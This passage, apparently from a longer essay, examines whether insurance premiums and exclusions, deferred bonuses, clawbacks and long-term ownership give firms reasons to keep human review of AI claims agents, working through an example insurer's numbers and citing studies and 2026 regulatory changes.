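| $150 million (the whole loss) | $12 million |

A manager who considers only wages and the premium will still drop review with either of the policies on sale. The premium would give her a reason to keep review only if the coverage limit exceeded 100 million dollars.

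### Exclusions and new policies

Most firms probably pay no extra premium today when they remove human review of AI. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from older policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*), after "silent cyber", the hacking losses that ordinary policies turned out to cover twenty years ago although nobody had priced them.

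Insurers have begun to address AI explicitly, mostly by removing cover. *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, published by The Decoder, cites a November 2025 Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related losses. Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG told Illinois regulators that claims were likely to increase, but AIG has no current plans to use its exclusion, according to CSIS.

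In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the forms that most American general liability insurers build on, followed with standard wordings. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three. Form CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, which includes harms such as defamation, and CG 35 08 applies to a company's products and completed work. The definition of generative AI includes any model that is trained on data and can create "content or responses", which is broad enough to include most claims agents.

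Regulators have rarely objected. CSIS cites a report that they approved more than 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* puts approvals at just over 41% and refusals at under 1%, so the two counts may differ mainly in how many undecided requests they include. Insurers that have approval may not use it, and Joe Lam, who helped write the standard forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

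Insurers that cover hacking and other computer losses have been slower to withdraw. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that most are clarifying how their policies apply to AI rather than adding exclusions. Coverage is harder to determine when there is no attacker, because some insurers may not count an agent's own costly decision as a cyber event.

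General liability insurance would cover little of the disaster in the running example, even without an exclusion, because it pays for harm to other people and the firm has mainly paid out its own money. According to CSIS, cover for lost financial assets usually requires a separate crime policy, which most companies don't have. The firm may therefore have had little cover for this loss before any exclusion was added.

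New policies fill part of the gap. Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, pays when a model's performance falls below an agreed level. This suits a system that gradually gets worse, but a fault affecting one payment in a hundred could cause very large losses while average performance stays above that level. AXA XL added AI cover to its cyber policies in 2024, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, not for those that use a service such as ChatGPT. OpenAI reportedly has up to 300 million dollars of cover for emerging AI risks, so insurers can assemble large sums for one important customer. Trout and colleagues describe the specialist policies as expensive, scarce and often narrow.

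### What an exclusion leaves unpriced

A manager can learn from an exclusion that an insurer won't cover AI risk at the old premium, but not how large the risk is or how much of it human review removes. An exclusion worded like Berkley's applies equally to a firm that checks every payment and a firm that checks none, so a firm that drops review pays no more for insurance.

An insurance exclusion ends moral hazard because the firm again bears the whole loss. But it gives managers a reason to keep human reviewers only if they already understand the potential loss and expect to still be at the firm when it happens.

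Many managers may not know that their insurance cover for AI has changed. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, warns insurance brokers that most of their clients haven't checked. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, reports a similar warning from Erin Kenneally, whose company wants to sell insurers the evidence they need to price AI. Both the brokers and Kenneally would gain if worried companies bought more cover, but the warnings are plausible because a clause in a renewal document is easy to miss, especially for a head of claims who doesn't buy the insurance.

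CSIS has the opposite worry, that exclusions could slow the adoption of AI because many businesses treat an activity they can't insure as if it were prohibited. An exclusion would then work like an infinitely high premium and stop businesses from using carefully reviewed agents as well as unreviewed ones.

### Underwriters and unknown odds

Experiments suggest that insurers tend to charge too much when they know the odds of a loss are uncertain. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) reports a survey of actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers) about the premiums they would set. All three groups were averse to ambiguity, meaning that they charged more when the probability of a loss was uncertain. Worry about insolvency also seemed to influence their prices.

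*Pricing Insurance and Warranties* (Hogarth and Kunreuther, 1992) describes a study in which actuaries advised an imaginary computer manufacturer on the price of a warranty. They suggested considerably higher prices when the probability of a breakdown was ambiguous. When all the computers would break down together, the actuaries' prices did not fit expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice under risk. AI agents that share a model could also fail together.

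*Is Imprecise Knowledge Better Than Conflicting Expertise?*, a later experiment by Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues, tested how two kinds of ambiguity affected the prices American insurers set for flood, hurricane and house fire cover. According to *Reasoning about extreme events*, by Vasiljevic, Weick and colleagues, two advisers either agreed on a probability of 1%, agreed on a range from 0.5% to 2%, or disagreed, with one saying 0.5% and the other 2%. Both kinds of ambiguity raised premiums, and for catastrophes disagreement raised them most. Some of the increase may have arisen because the midpoint between 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, which is higher than 1%. But that would not explain why insurers charged more for disagreement than for a range with the same endpoints.

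These prices were hypothetical, and no competitor could undercut them. If real insurers behave the same way, their caution will push firms to keep review, sometimes when they would do better to drop it. Suppose an insurer doubles its premiums because it is unsure about AI. If a firm with cursory reviewers dropped them, its premium would rise from 18 million dollars to 30 million, so it would keep the reviewers even though they cost more than they are worth. The firm could also decline to buy cover at twice the expected loss, and its managers would again have no yearly bill for the risk.

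### Premiums after disasters and in quiet years

Actual markets look less cautious. Vasiljevic and colleagues cite research that attributes the rise in premiums after Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992 to how vivid the disaster was. They also report that reinsurance prices tend to fall as time passes after a catastrophe. The availability heuristic would predict this pattern, which resembles how households buy flood insurance after a flood and later let it lapse.

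Changes in insurers' capital could also explain why premiums rise after a disaster and fall in quiet years. A disaster uses up the money that insurers hold to pay claims, so they can offer less cover and charge more for it. In quiet years the money returns and competition lowers the price, even if nobody's estimate of the risk has changed. Prices for unrelated risks would help to distinguish the two explanations, because a shortage of capital after a hurricane should also make earthquake cover more expensive. Under either explanation, though, a low premium is equally misleading to a firm deciding whether to remove human review.

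Terrorism is the clearest case of insurers overlooking a disaster. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Reducing Losses From Extreme Events* recounts that before September 2001, insurers neither charged for terrorism risk nor excluded it from standard commercial policies, despite the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. The 2001 attacks cost them about $35 billion in claims, according to Vasiljevic and colleagues, and most insurers stopped offering terrorism coverage.

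Cyber insurance went through a milder version of this. Trout and colleagues argue that while premiums were low, competition kept underwriters from requiring basic precautions such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). Ransomware attacks then surged, and premiums rose abruptly in 2020 and 2021. CSIS cites a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who concluded that cyber insurers had competed more on price and breadth of coverage than on improving customers' security.

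### Correction, or the same error later

Insurers have a large advantage over a single firm because they can pool experience. An insurer with 200 customers running unreviewed agents at an annual failure rate of 0.10 would expect 20 failures a year, enough to correct a badly wrong estimate quickly. Nuclear insurers made a reasonable estimate from much less experience. Trout and colleagues report that these insurers initially expected one serious incident in about 400 reactor-years, which a later study found to be of the right order of magnitude. A government report of the time had given a figure of one in 20,000.

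The timing of the AI exclusions is also evidence in insurers' favour. Insurers began to withdraw cover before a disaster caused by an AI agent had cost them billions, whereas they had not withdrawn terrorism cover before a loss of that size. But they were reacting to a rapid rise in lawsuits, many of them about copyright, privacy or discrimination. This shows that insurers respond to frequent claims, though responding to the risk of a failure expected once in ten years at each firm is harder.

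Shared models also limit what insurers can learn from pooling. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so an insurer might see no failures for years and then hundreds at once. An estimate as rough as the nuclear insurers' might not be accurate enough here either. If an insurer estimated the rate without review at 0.03 instead of 0.10, it would raise the firm's premium by only $1.5 million.

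Competition makes the error more likely to return, for the reason Guttentag and Herring gave about banks. An insurer that charges 12 million dollars extra for an unreviewed agent will lose the firm's business to a rival that charges 6 million. If insurers' estimates fall from 0.25 after a disaster to 0.0625 in the quiet years, as managers' did in the earlier example, the extra premium will fall from about 35 million dollars to about 6 million. The firm will restore review just after a disaster and drop it again once cover is cheap.

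With full cover, the firm would keep human review only if doing so cut its premium of 15 million by more than 8 million, or 53%. That is larger than the discounts for good practice that Trout and colleagues report, which are up to 25% from cyber insurers and about 40% from nuclear insurers. An insurer convinced that review prevents four failures in five could justify an 80% discount, but it would need strong evidence to offer that much.

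On this record, insurers seem likely to correct managers who underestimate the risk of failures common enough to produce claims every year, but to make the same mistake about the rarest ones. A firm can still seek insurers' judgement without relying on the market to impose it. Before dropping review, it could ask several insurers to quote for the same cover with and without review. Any extra charge for ambiguity would inflate the difference between the quotes, but insurers would risk their own money by setting that difference too low.

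## Deferred pay, clawbacks and long-term ownership

If a firm can't get a reliable price from an insurer for a distant failure, it can still change how it pays its managers. It can defer a bonus until years after the manager earned it, or use a clawback to take back pay it has already awarded or handed over. Either way, the manager still has something to lose after she moves on. Long-term ownership changes the outlook of the people above her, because an owner who never plans to sell gains nothing from a saving that will later cost the firm more.

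### Keeping a manager's money at risk

The head of claims who will leave in three years drops human review because doing so earns her 480,000 dollars in bonuses at an expected personal cost of about 300,000. Suppose her contract keeps the same 1.5 million dollars at risk for another five years after she leaves, and nobody restores review in that time. Over the eight years, the chance of a failure is 1 − e^(−0.16), or about 15%, with review and 1 − e^(−0.8), or about 55%, without it. Dropping review therefore adds 40 percentage points, at an expected cost to her of about 600,000 dollars. This exceeds her bonuses, so she keeps review. Keeping the money at risk for about two and a half years after she leaves would be enough to offset the bonuses.

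But this works only if she knows how dangerous the unreviewed agent is. If the failure rate without review is 0.10 but she believes it is 0.05, she will estimate her expected cost over eight years at about 270,000 dollars and drop review anyway.

| Her estimate of the failure rate without review | Expected cost with money at risk for 3 years | Expected cost with money at risk for 8 years |
|---|---|---|
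| 0.05 | $122,000 (drops review) | $273,000 (drops review) |
| 0.10 | $301,000 (drops review) | $604,000 (keeps review) |

With eight years at risk, she keeps review if she thinks the rate is above about 0.079. The firm as a whole breaks even at 0.073, so the longer contract brings her interests very close to the firm's, but it doesn't change her estimate of the rate.

The 1.5 million is also hard to hold back. Part of it is damage to her career, whose timing no contract can set, and few heads of claims earn enough for the firm to withhold the rest. Deferring the bonus is cheaper. If the firm pays the 480,000 dollars only at the end of the eighth year, and only if no failure has happened, she can expect to collect about 216,000 after dropping review. That is less than the 300,000 she can expect to lose from a failure during her three years, so she keeps review.

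### The rules in late 2026

American law on clawbacks would not apply to her. The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Rule 10D-1 in *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* (2022), and the stock exchanges' matching standards took effect in October 2023. The National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026) explains that listed companies must have a policy for recovering incentive pay from current and former executives if it was based on figures that the company later restated. Recovery is limited to the amount above what the executives would have received on the corrected figures.

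If the insurer's agent pays out 150 million dollars in error, the company can report that loss accurately. Its earlier accounts were also accurate, since claims-handling costs did fall. The company has nothing to restate, so the SEC's clawback rule does not apply. Extending the rule to safety failures would probably take a new law, because the statute behind it requires "an accounting restatement due to the material noncompliance" of the company with reporting requirements. Latham & Watkins' *Is the SEC Clawback Rule Unlawful* argues that the SEC has already gone further than Congress allowed.

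European banking regulators' pay rules cover much more than accounting errors, but the regulators have begun to loosen them. Until October 2025, the best-paid senior bankers in Britain had to wait up to seven years for the last of a bonus, and up to another year before they could sell any shares they received as part of it. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025) cut the minimum deferral period to four years for everyone the rules cover. Banks must defer 40% of a bonus up to £660,000 and 60% of anything above that, and the deferred part can now start to vest in the first year. The policy does not apply to insurers.

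The regulator defended the choice of four years with an analysis of how long bad decisions at banks had taken to surface. About 70% of the bad outcomes came to light within four years, and fewer than half within three. These figures include only discovered outcomes, so they probably understate how long bad decisions take to surface. Rare automation failures would take much longer. At 0.10 failures a year per firm, it would take twelve years for 70% of firms to have their first one.

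In the European Union, banks must defer part of a bonus for at least four to five years, according to the consultancy Mercer, though small banks and staff with small bonuses are exempt. The EU also caps bonuses at 100% of salary, or 200% if shareholders agree, while Britain abolished its cap in 2023. In *Competitiveness of the Banking Sector and the Single Market in Banking* (July 2026), the European Commission said it was assessing changes to the pay rules to reduce complexity and unintended effects on how banks pay people, but it had not yet proposed any.

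Both reviews came long after the crisis that produced the rules, and Guttentag and Herring would have expected safeguards to weaken after a long calm. But regulators could also have learned that some of the rules did more harm than good. The British authorities gave a reason of this kind in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025). They hoped shorter waits for bonuses would reverse a shift towards fixed salaries, which a bank can't easily cut when a decision turns out badly.

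Deferral terms like Britain's would not stop the head of claims from dropping review. Suppose the insurer defers 40% of each yearly bonus of 160,000 dollars, pays it in four equal yearly installments, and cancels whatever is unpaid if a failure happens. If she drops review, she can expect to forfeit about 68,000 of her 480,000 dollars in bonuses. The remaining 412,000 is still more than the 300,000 that a failure during her term would cost her on average.

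British banks can also claw back bonuses for seven to ten years after awarding them if there is severe underperformance. If the insurer were certain to take back each bonus after any failure within seven years of its award, the manager could expect to keep only about $196,000, and she would not drop human review. The clawback would deter her only if she believed the insurer would enforce it more than half the time.

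### When companies take pay back

Many American companies adopted clawback policies before the law required them, and some policies cover misconduct or, as at Boeing, conduct that makes products unsafe. By 2013 about 80% of S&P 500 companies had a policy, according to the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Clawback provisions* (2016). But when the finance professor Ilona Babenko studied 272 companies that had a policy and restated their accounts, she found that fewer than ten had taken back any pay.

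The same article describes the best-known exception. In September 2016 John Stumpf, the chief executive of Wells Fargo, gave up more than $40 million in share awards after the bank admitted that employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened accounts without customers' permission. He retired soon afterwards. In April 2017 the board also took back $28 million it had already paid him and cancelled about $47 million in options held by Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branches.

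The Wells Fargo case shows that a board can recover very large sums without an accounting restatement, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. The misconduct had happened many thousands of times, regulators had documented it, politicians were demanding punishment, and the bank still held most of the money because it had not vested. An insurer that suffered one failure six years after a manager left would have to show that her decision had caused it.

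### What managers do under a clawback

A clawback that applies only to misstated accounts might encourage managers to cut human review. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management*, compared 236 companies that had voluntarily adopted clawbacks with 236 similar companies that had not. After adoption, managers relied less on flattering accounting judgements, such as a low allowance for bad debts, and more on business decisions that raise this year's profit, such as cutting research or overheads. Overall, they managed earnings no less than before.

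The shift came mostly from fast-growing companies and those whose shareholders traded often, where managers have the most to lose by missing a forecast. Adopters that made more of these cuts had higher profits and share returns, but the advantage disappeared after three years. The companies had chosen to adopt clawbacks, so something the matching missed could explain part of the difference. Still, the pattern fits what finance executives told Graham and colleagues, that auditors seldom challenge ordinary business decisions.

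Boards may add to this pressure. A study publicised by the American Accounting Association found that companies with clawbacks tied their finance chiefs' bonuses more closely to accounting results than other companies did. The closer tie is reasonable if clawbacks make the accounts more trustworthy, but it also increases the reward for cutting any expense.

Other evidence suggests that clawbacks make managers more careful. In *Clawback Provisions and Firm Risk*, Babenko, Bennett and colleagues (2023) found that companies with clawbacks had less volatile share prices, apparently because they invested and borrowed more cautiously, and that shareholders gained on average. A 2019 version of the paper also reported that these companies acted earlier to manage legal, environmental and cyberattack risks. The cyberattack result is the closest to the insurer's problem, because cyberattacks are also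 rare and costly.

Share-price volatility, however, is a poor measure of the risk of a rare disaster. If an insurer dropped human review of its AI, its share price could stay steady until a failure occurred. To find out whether clawbacks make managers keep safeguards such as human review, researchers would have to count the safeguards.

### When compulsory deferral backfires

A law that forces firms to defer bonuses can lead to more risk-taking, even if every manager responds sensibly to her own contract. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) shows this in a model of a bank whose manager can lower its failure rate for years by working harder at managing risk. Nobody sees her effort, but the longer the bank survives, the better the evidence that she was careful, so shareholders pay her a bonus that depends on survival. They don't delay it indefinitely,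 because she values money less the later it comes.

The insurer's figures show how these two effects pull against each other. Suppose the head of claims will receive 1 million dollars after T years if there has been no failure, and she discounts the future at 10% a year. Keeping review raises the present value of that promise by

e^(−0.12T) − e^(−0.20T)

million dollars.

| Years until payment | Chance of payment with review | Chance of payment without review | What keeping review is worth to her today |
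|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 74% | $149,000 |
| 6 | 89% | 55% | $186,000 |
| 10 | 82% | 37% | $166,000 |
| 20 | 67% | 14% | $72,000 |

The incentive is strongest when payment is deferred for a little over six years. Delaying it further weakens the incentive, because the payment becomes very remote and very likely to be lost through bad luck even if human review is kept.

A firm could respond to a deferral rule by promising a larger bonus, so Hoffmann and colleagues model what shareholders would choose. In their model, shareholders want too much risk because they expect the government to rescue the bank's creditors, which lets the bank borrow cheaply. A deferral rule doesn't change that preference, but it makes managers more expensive to motivate, like a tax. Shareholders will ask for more care only if the rule adds less to the cost of a careful manager than to the cost of a careless one.

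Moderate deferral reliably has this effect when managers have good offers elsewhere. The bank has to match those offers, so it can't make managers more careful just by paying them more. It has to make their pay depend on survival over a longer period, so a bank that wants careful managers would have deferred pay even without the rule. The rule costs that bank nothing, but a bank content with less care has to change its contracts. If managers lack good offers, the result depends on how quickly failures reveal who was careless.

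In the model, very long deferral always leads shareholders to settle for less care, because more care requires larger bonuses and larger bonuses cost more to delay. Clawbacks on bonuses add little, because shareholders who must defer a bonus for four years will already make it depend on the bank surviving those four years. If a manager can leave for another job, the bank can make up for the harsher terms by raising her salary, unless the clawback covers salary too.

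In a 2021 summary of *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, Hoffmann and colleagues recommend making shareholders put up more of the bank's capital. Shareholders who will bear the losses have their own reason to write careful contracts, and they know more about each job than a regulator does.

The insurer in the running example bears the whole loss, so its shareholders would want to keep human review. Its board can defer the head of claims' bonus without any law, and can defer it for six years instead of twenty. The theory matters more if customers would bear most of the 150 million. The shareholders would then want to remove review, and if a law delayed the bonus she earns for cutting costs, they could raise her salary or promote her instead.

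Some of this has happened at banks. The summary cites evidence that they changed other parts of pay in response to regulation, and British regulators complained of the same shift towards salaries. But a report for the European Commission by the institute for financial services (2016) was more favourable. It judged that deferring pay and cancelling unpaid bonuses were effective incentives, found problems with clawing back money already paid, and could not confirm that banks were losing staff to unregulated firms.

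A manager who accepts deferred pay will want compensation for the delay. If she discounts at 10% a year, a dollar in four years is worth about 67 cents to her now, so the firm has to promise about $1.49 to replace each dollar it used to pay immediately. For one head of claims, the extra pay is small compared with an average loss of $4 million a year, but it becomes expensive if the firm also defers pay for thousands of people who could never cause a disaster.

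She could also try to undo the deferral by privately hedging against the loss of her deferred pay. A 2001 study by Carr Bettis, John Bizjak and Michael Lemmon looked at American executives and directors who had hedged against a fall in their own company's shares. It found that the hedges reduced their effective ownership by about a quarter on average. British rules forbid bankers to hedge deferred pay. A cash bonus that depends on the insurer avoiding an AI failure would be hard to hedge anyway, because that risk isn't traded on any market.

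### Owners who don't plan to sell

In Stein's model, managers borrow from future earnings because they or their shareholders care about today's share price. A family that intends to pass the insurer on to its grandchildren does not need to impress investors, so it has no such reason. Dropping review would cost it an average of 4 million dollars a year for as long as it owned the company.

In 2003 Ronald Anderson and David Reeb reported that founding families were present in about a third of S&P 500 companies, and that these companies performed better than the others. In 2010 Pascual Berrone and colleagues studied 194 American companies that had to report their emissions and found that family-controlled ones polluted less, especially close to home. This suggests that some families care about harm that would damage their name, but pollution is continuous and visible, unlike a failure that happens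 once in ten years.

The benefit of family ownership may come more from founders than from their families. An heir may plan decades ahead and still estimate risks poorly. Belén Villalonga and Raphael Amit found in 2006 that family ownership of large American companies added value when the founder was chief executive or chairman, but that value fell when a descendant ran the company. Morten Bennedsen and colleagues compared Danish companies that passed to a relative with those that hired an outsider. Companies were more likely to stay in the family if the departing chief executive's first child was a boy, so the researchers used the child's sex to estimate the effect of family succession. They found that profitability relative to assets fell by at least four percentage points when a relative took over.

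Long-term ownership also doesn't guarantee good maintenance. The Morandi Bridge in Genoa collapsed in 2018, killing 43 people, and prosecutors blamed years of neglected maintenance. The Benetton family had been the leading shareholder in the motorway operator's parent company for almost two decades, and had good reason to expect that it would still hold its stake if the bridge failed.

Foundations own several large Danish companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. A foundation has no heirs and usually can't sell control. In a 2018 study, Steen Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned companies in Denmark had more stable ownership, borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than other companies. The companies that founders leave to foundations tend to be sound already, which could account for some of the difference. Foundation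 ownership also doesn't always shield managers from the stock market. In 2025 Novo Nordisk replaced its chief executive after its share price had fallen by more than half, even though its foundation held about three-quarters of the votes.

Founders can keep control after selling most of a company by holding shares with extra votes. This lets them ignore a bad quarter, but it also makes them very hard to remove. Research by Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste suggests that investors initially value such companies more highly than similar ones whose shares carry equal votes, and that the premium disappears within about a decade. The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued in 2017 that founders' extra votes should expire unless other shareholders renew them.

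### Anthropic's trust and its founders' vote

Anthropic combines founder control with something like a foundation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust began with five members who had no financial interest in the company, according to Anthropic, and its power to choose directors was to grow until it selected most of the board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust and published in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that the trust brings together experts in AI and ethics.

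When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, Fortune reported how the company would be controlled. A trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their holding company. They lose that control if the holding company has fewer than three founders for 90 days. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing the vote.

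This arrangement removes much of the pressure that Stein described. Public shareholders can't replace the board after a disappointing quarter, and no bidder can take over the company against the founders' wishes. The company could keep spending more on checking AI systems even if its share price fell. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* observed before the filing that the founders and the trust would hold power, rather than whoever bought the most stock.

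AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the 2026 structure, pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The filing addresses part of this criticism by setting out the trust's powers, which have no end date, but it allows amendments. If the founders' vote can carry an amendment, the trust protects the company's mission better from outside investors than from the founders.

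The law professor Jesse Fried raises a related worry about OpenAI, where a nonprofit foundation has formal control but nearly all its directors also sit on the company's board. He told Fortune (2026) that the people there now probably wouldn't do anything crazy in the near term, but that a governance arrangement has to work for decades, under successors "who are not as congenial." The same test applies to Anthropic's trustees, and nobody yet knows how they would act in a serious disagreement with the founders.

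Founders who expect to be in charge for twenty years may still underrate a danger, and an arrangement that lets them be patient also makes their mistakes harder to correct. A rival that cuts its safeguards can still win customers. A founder's long-term control also doesn't change every employment contract in the company. A department head who earns a yearly bonus for lower costs has the same reason to drop human review as the insurer's head of claims.

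### Remedies for mistaken beliefs

The easiest way to correct a manager who treats a small probability of failure as zero is to state the probability over a longer period. A failure rate of 0.10 a year means a 63% chance of at least one failure in ten years, compared with 18% at a rate of 0.02. In a 1978 study, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein told some people the tiny risk of a serious accident on one car journey, and others the much larger risk over a lifetime of driving. Of those who heard the lifetime figure, 39% expected to use their seat belts more, compared with 10% of those who heard the single-journey figure. The study measured people's intentions rather than their actual seat belt use, and the method requires someone to know the risk already.

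Stress tests make managers work through a disaster in detail, which makes it easier to imagine. Regulators have required them of large banks since the financial crisis, and Viral Acharya, Allen Berger and Raluca Roman found in 2018 that American banks subject to the tests lent less, particularly to risky borrowers. The drop in lending is hard to attribute to better beliefs about risk, because a bank that did badly could lose permission to pay dividends. A test that is too mild can do harm by reassuring people. The Belgian-French bank Dexia passed the European test in July 2011 and needed a government rescue that October.

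Near-miss reporting gives a firm evidence about disasters before it has one. American aviation adopted it after a crash that a warning might have prevented. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. Since 1976, pilots and controllers have been able to report such incidents in confidence to a system run by NASA, which shares the lessons with the whole industry.

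Flying has become far safer since then, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved, so the reporting system can't account for all of the gain. Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied the records of American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that airlines had fewer accidents after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses with no clear sign of danger, which are the ones an organisation most needs help to notice.

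People also fail to report most of what goes wrong. In a 2011 study, David Classen and colleagues found 393 cases of harm caused by medical care in the records of 795 patients at three American hospitals. The hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had recorded four of them. An insurer would do better to rely on its log of the payments that reviewers stop, since the log doesn't depend on anyone filing a report.

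One entry in that log could change the decision of the manager who puts the failure rate without review at 0.05 a year. Suppose she gives that estimate as much weight as if she had seen one failure in twenty years. In the next year, reviewers stop one fault that engineers think would have had an even chance of running for months. Her estimate rises to 2/22, or about 0.091, if she counts the fault, but falls to 0.048 if she counts only another year without a disaster. At the higher estimate, with her 1.5 million dollars at risk for eight years, her expected cost of dropping review is about 550,000 dollars, and she keeps review. If the money is at risk for only three years, the expected cost is about 270,000 dollars, and she still drops review and takes the bonus.
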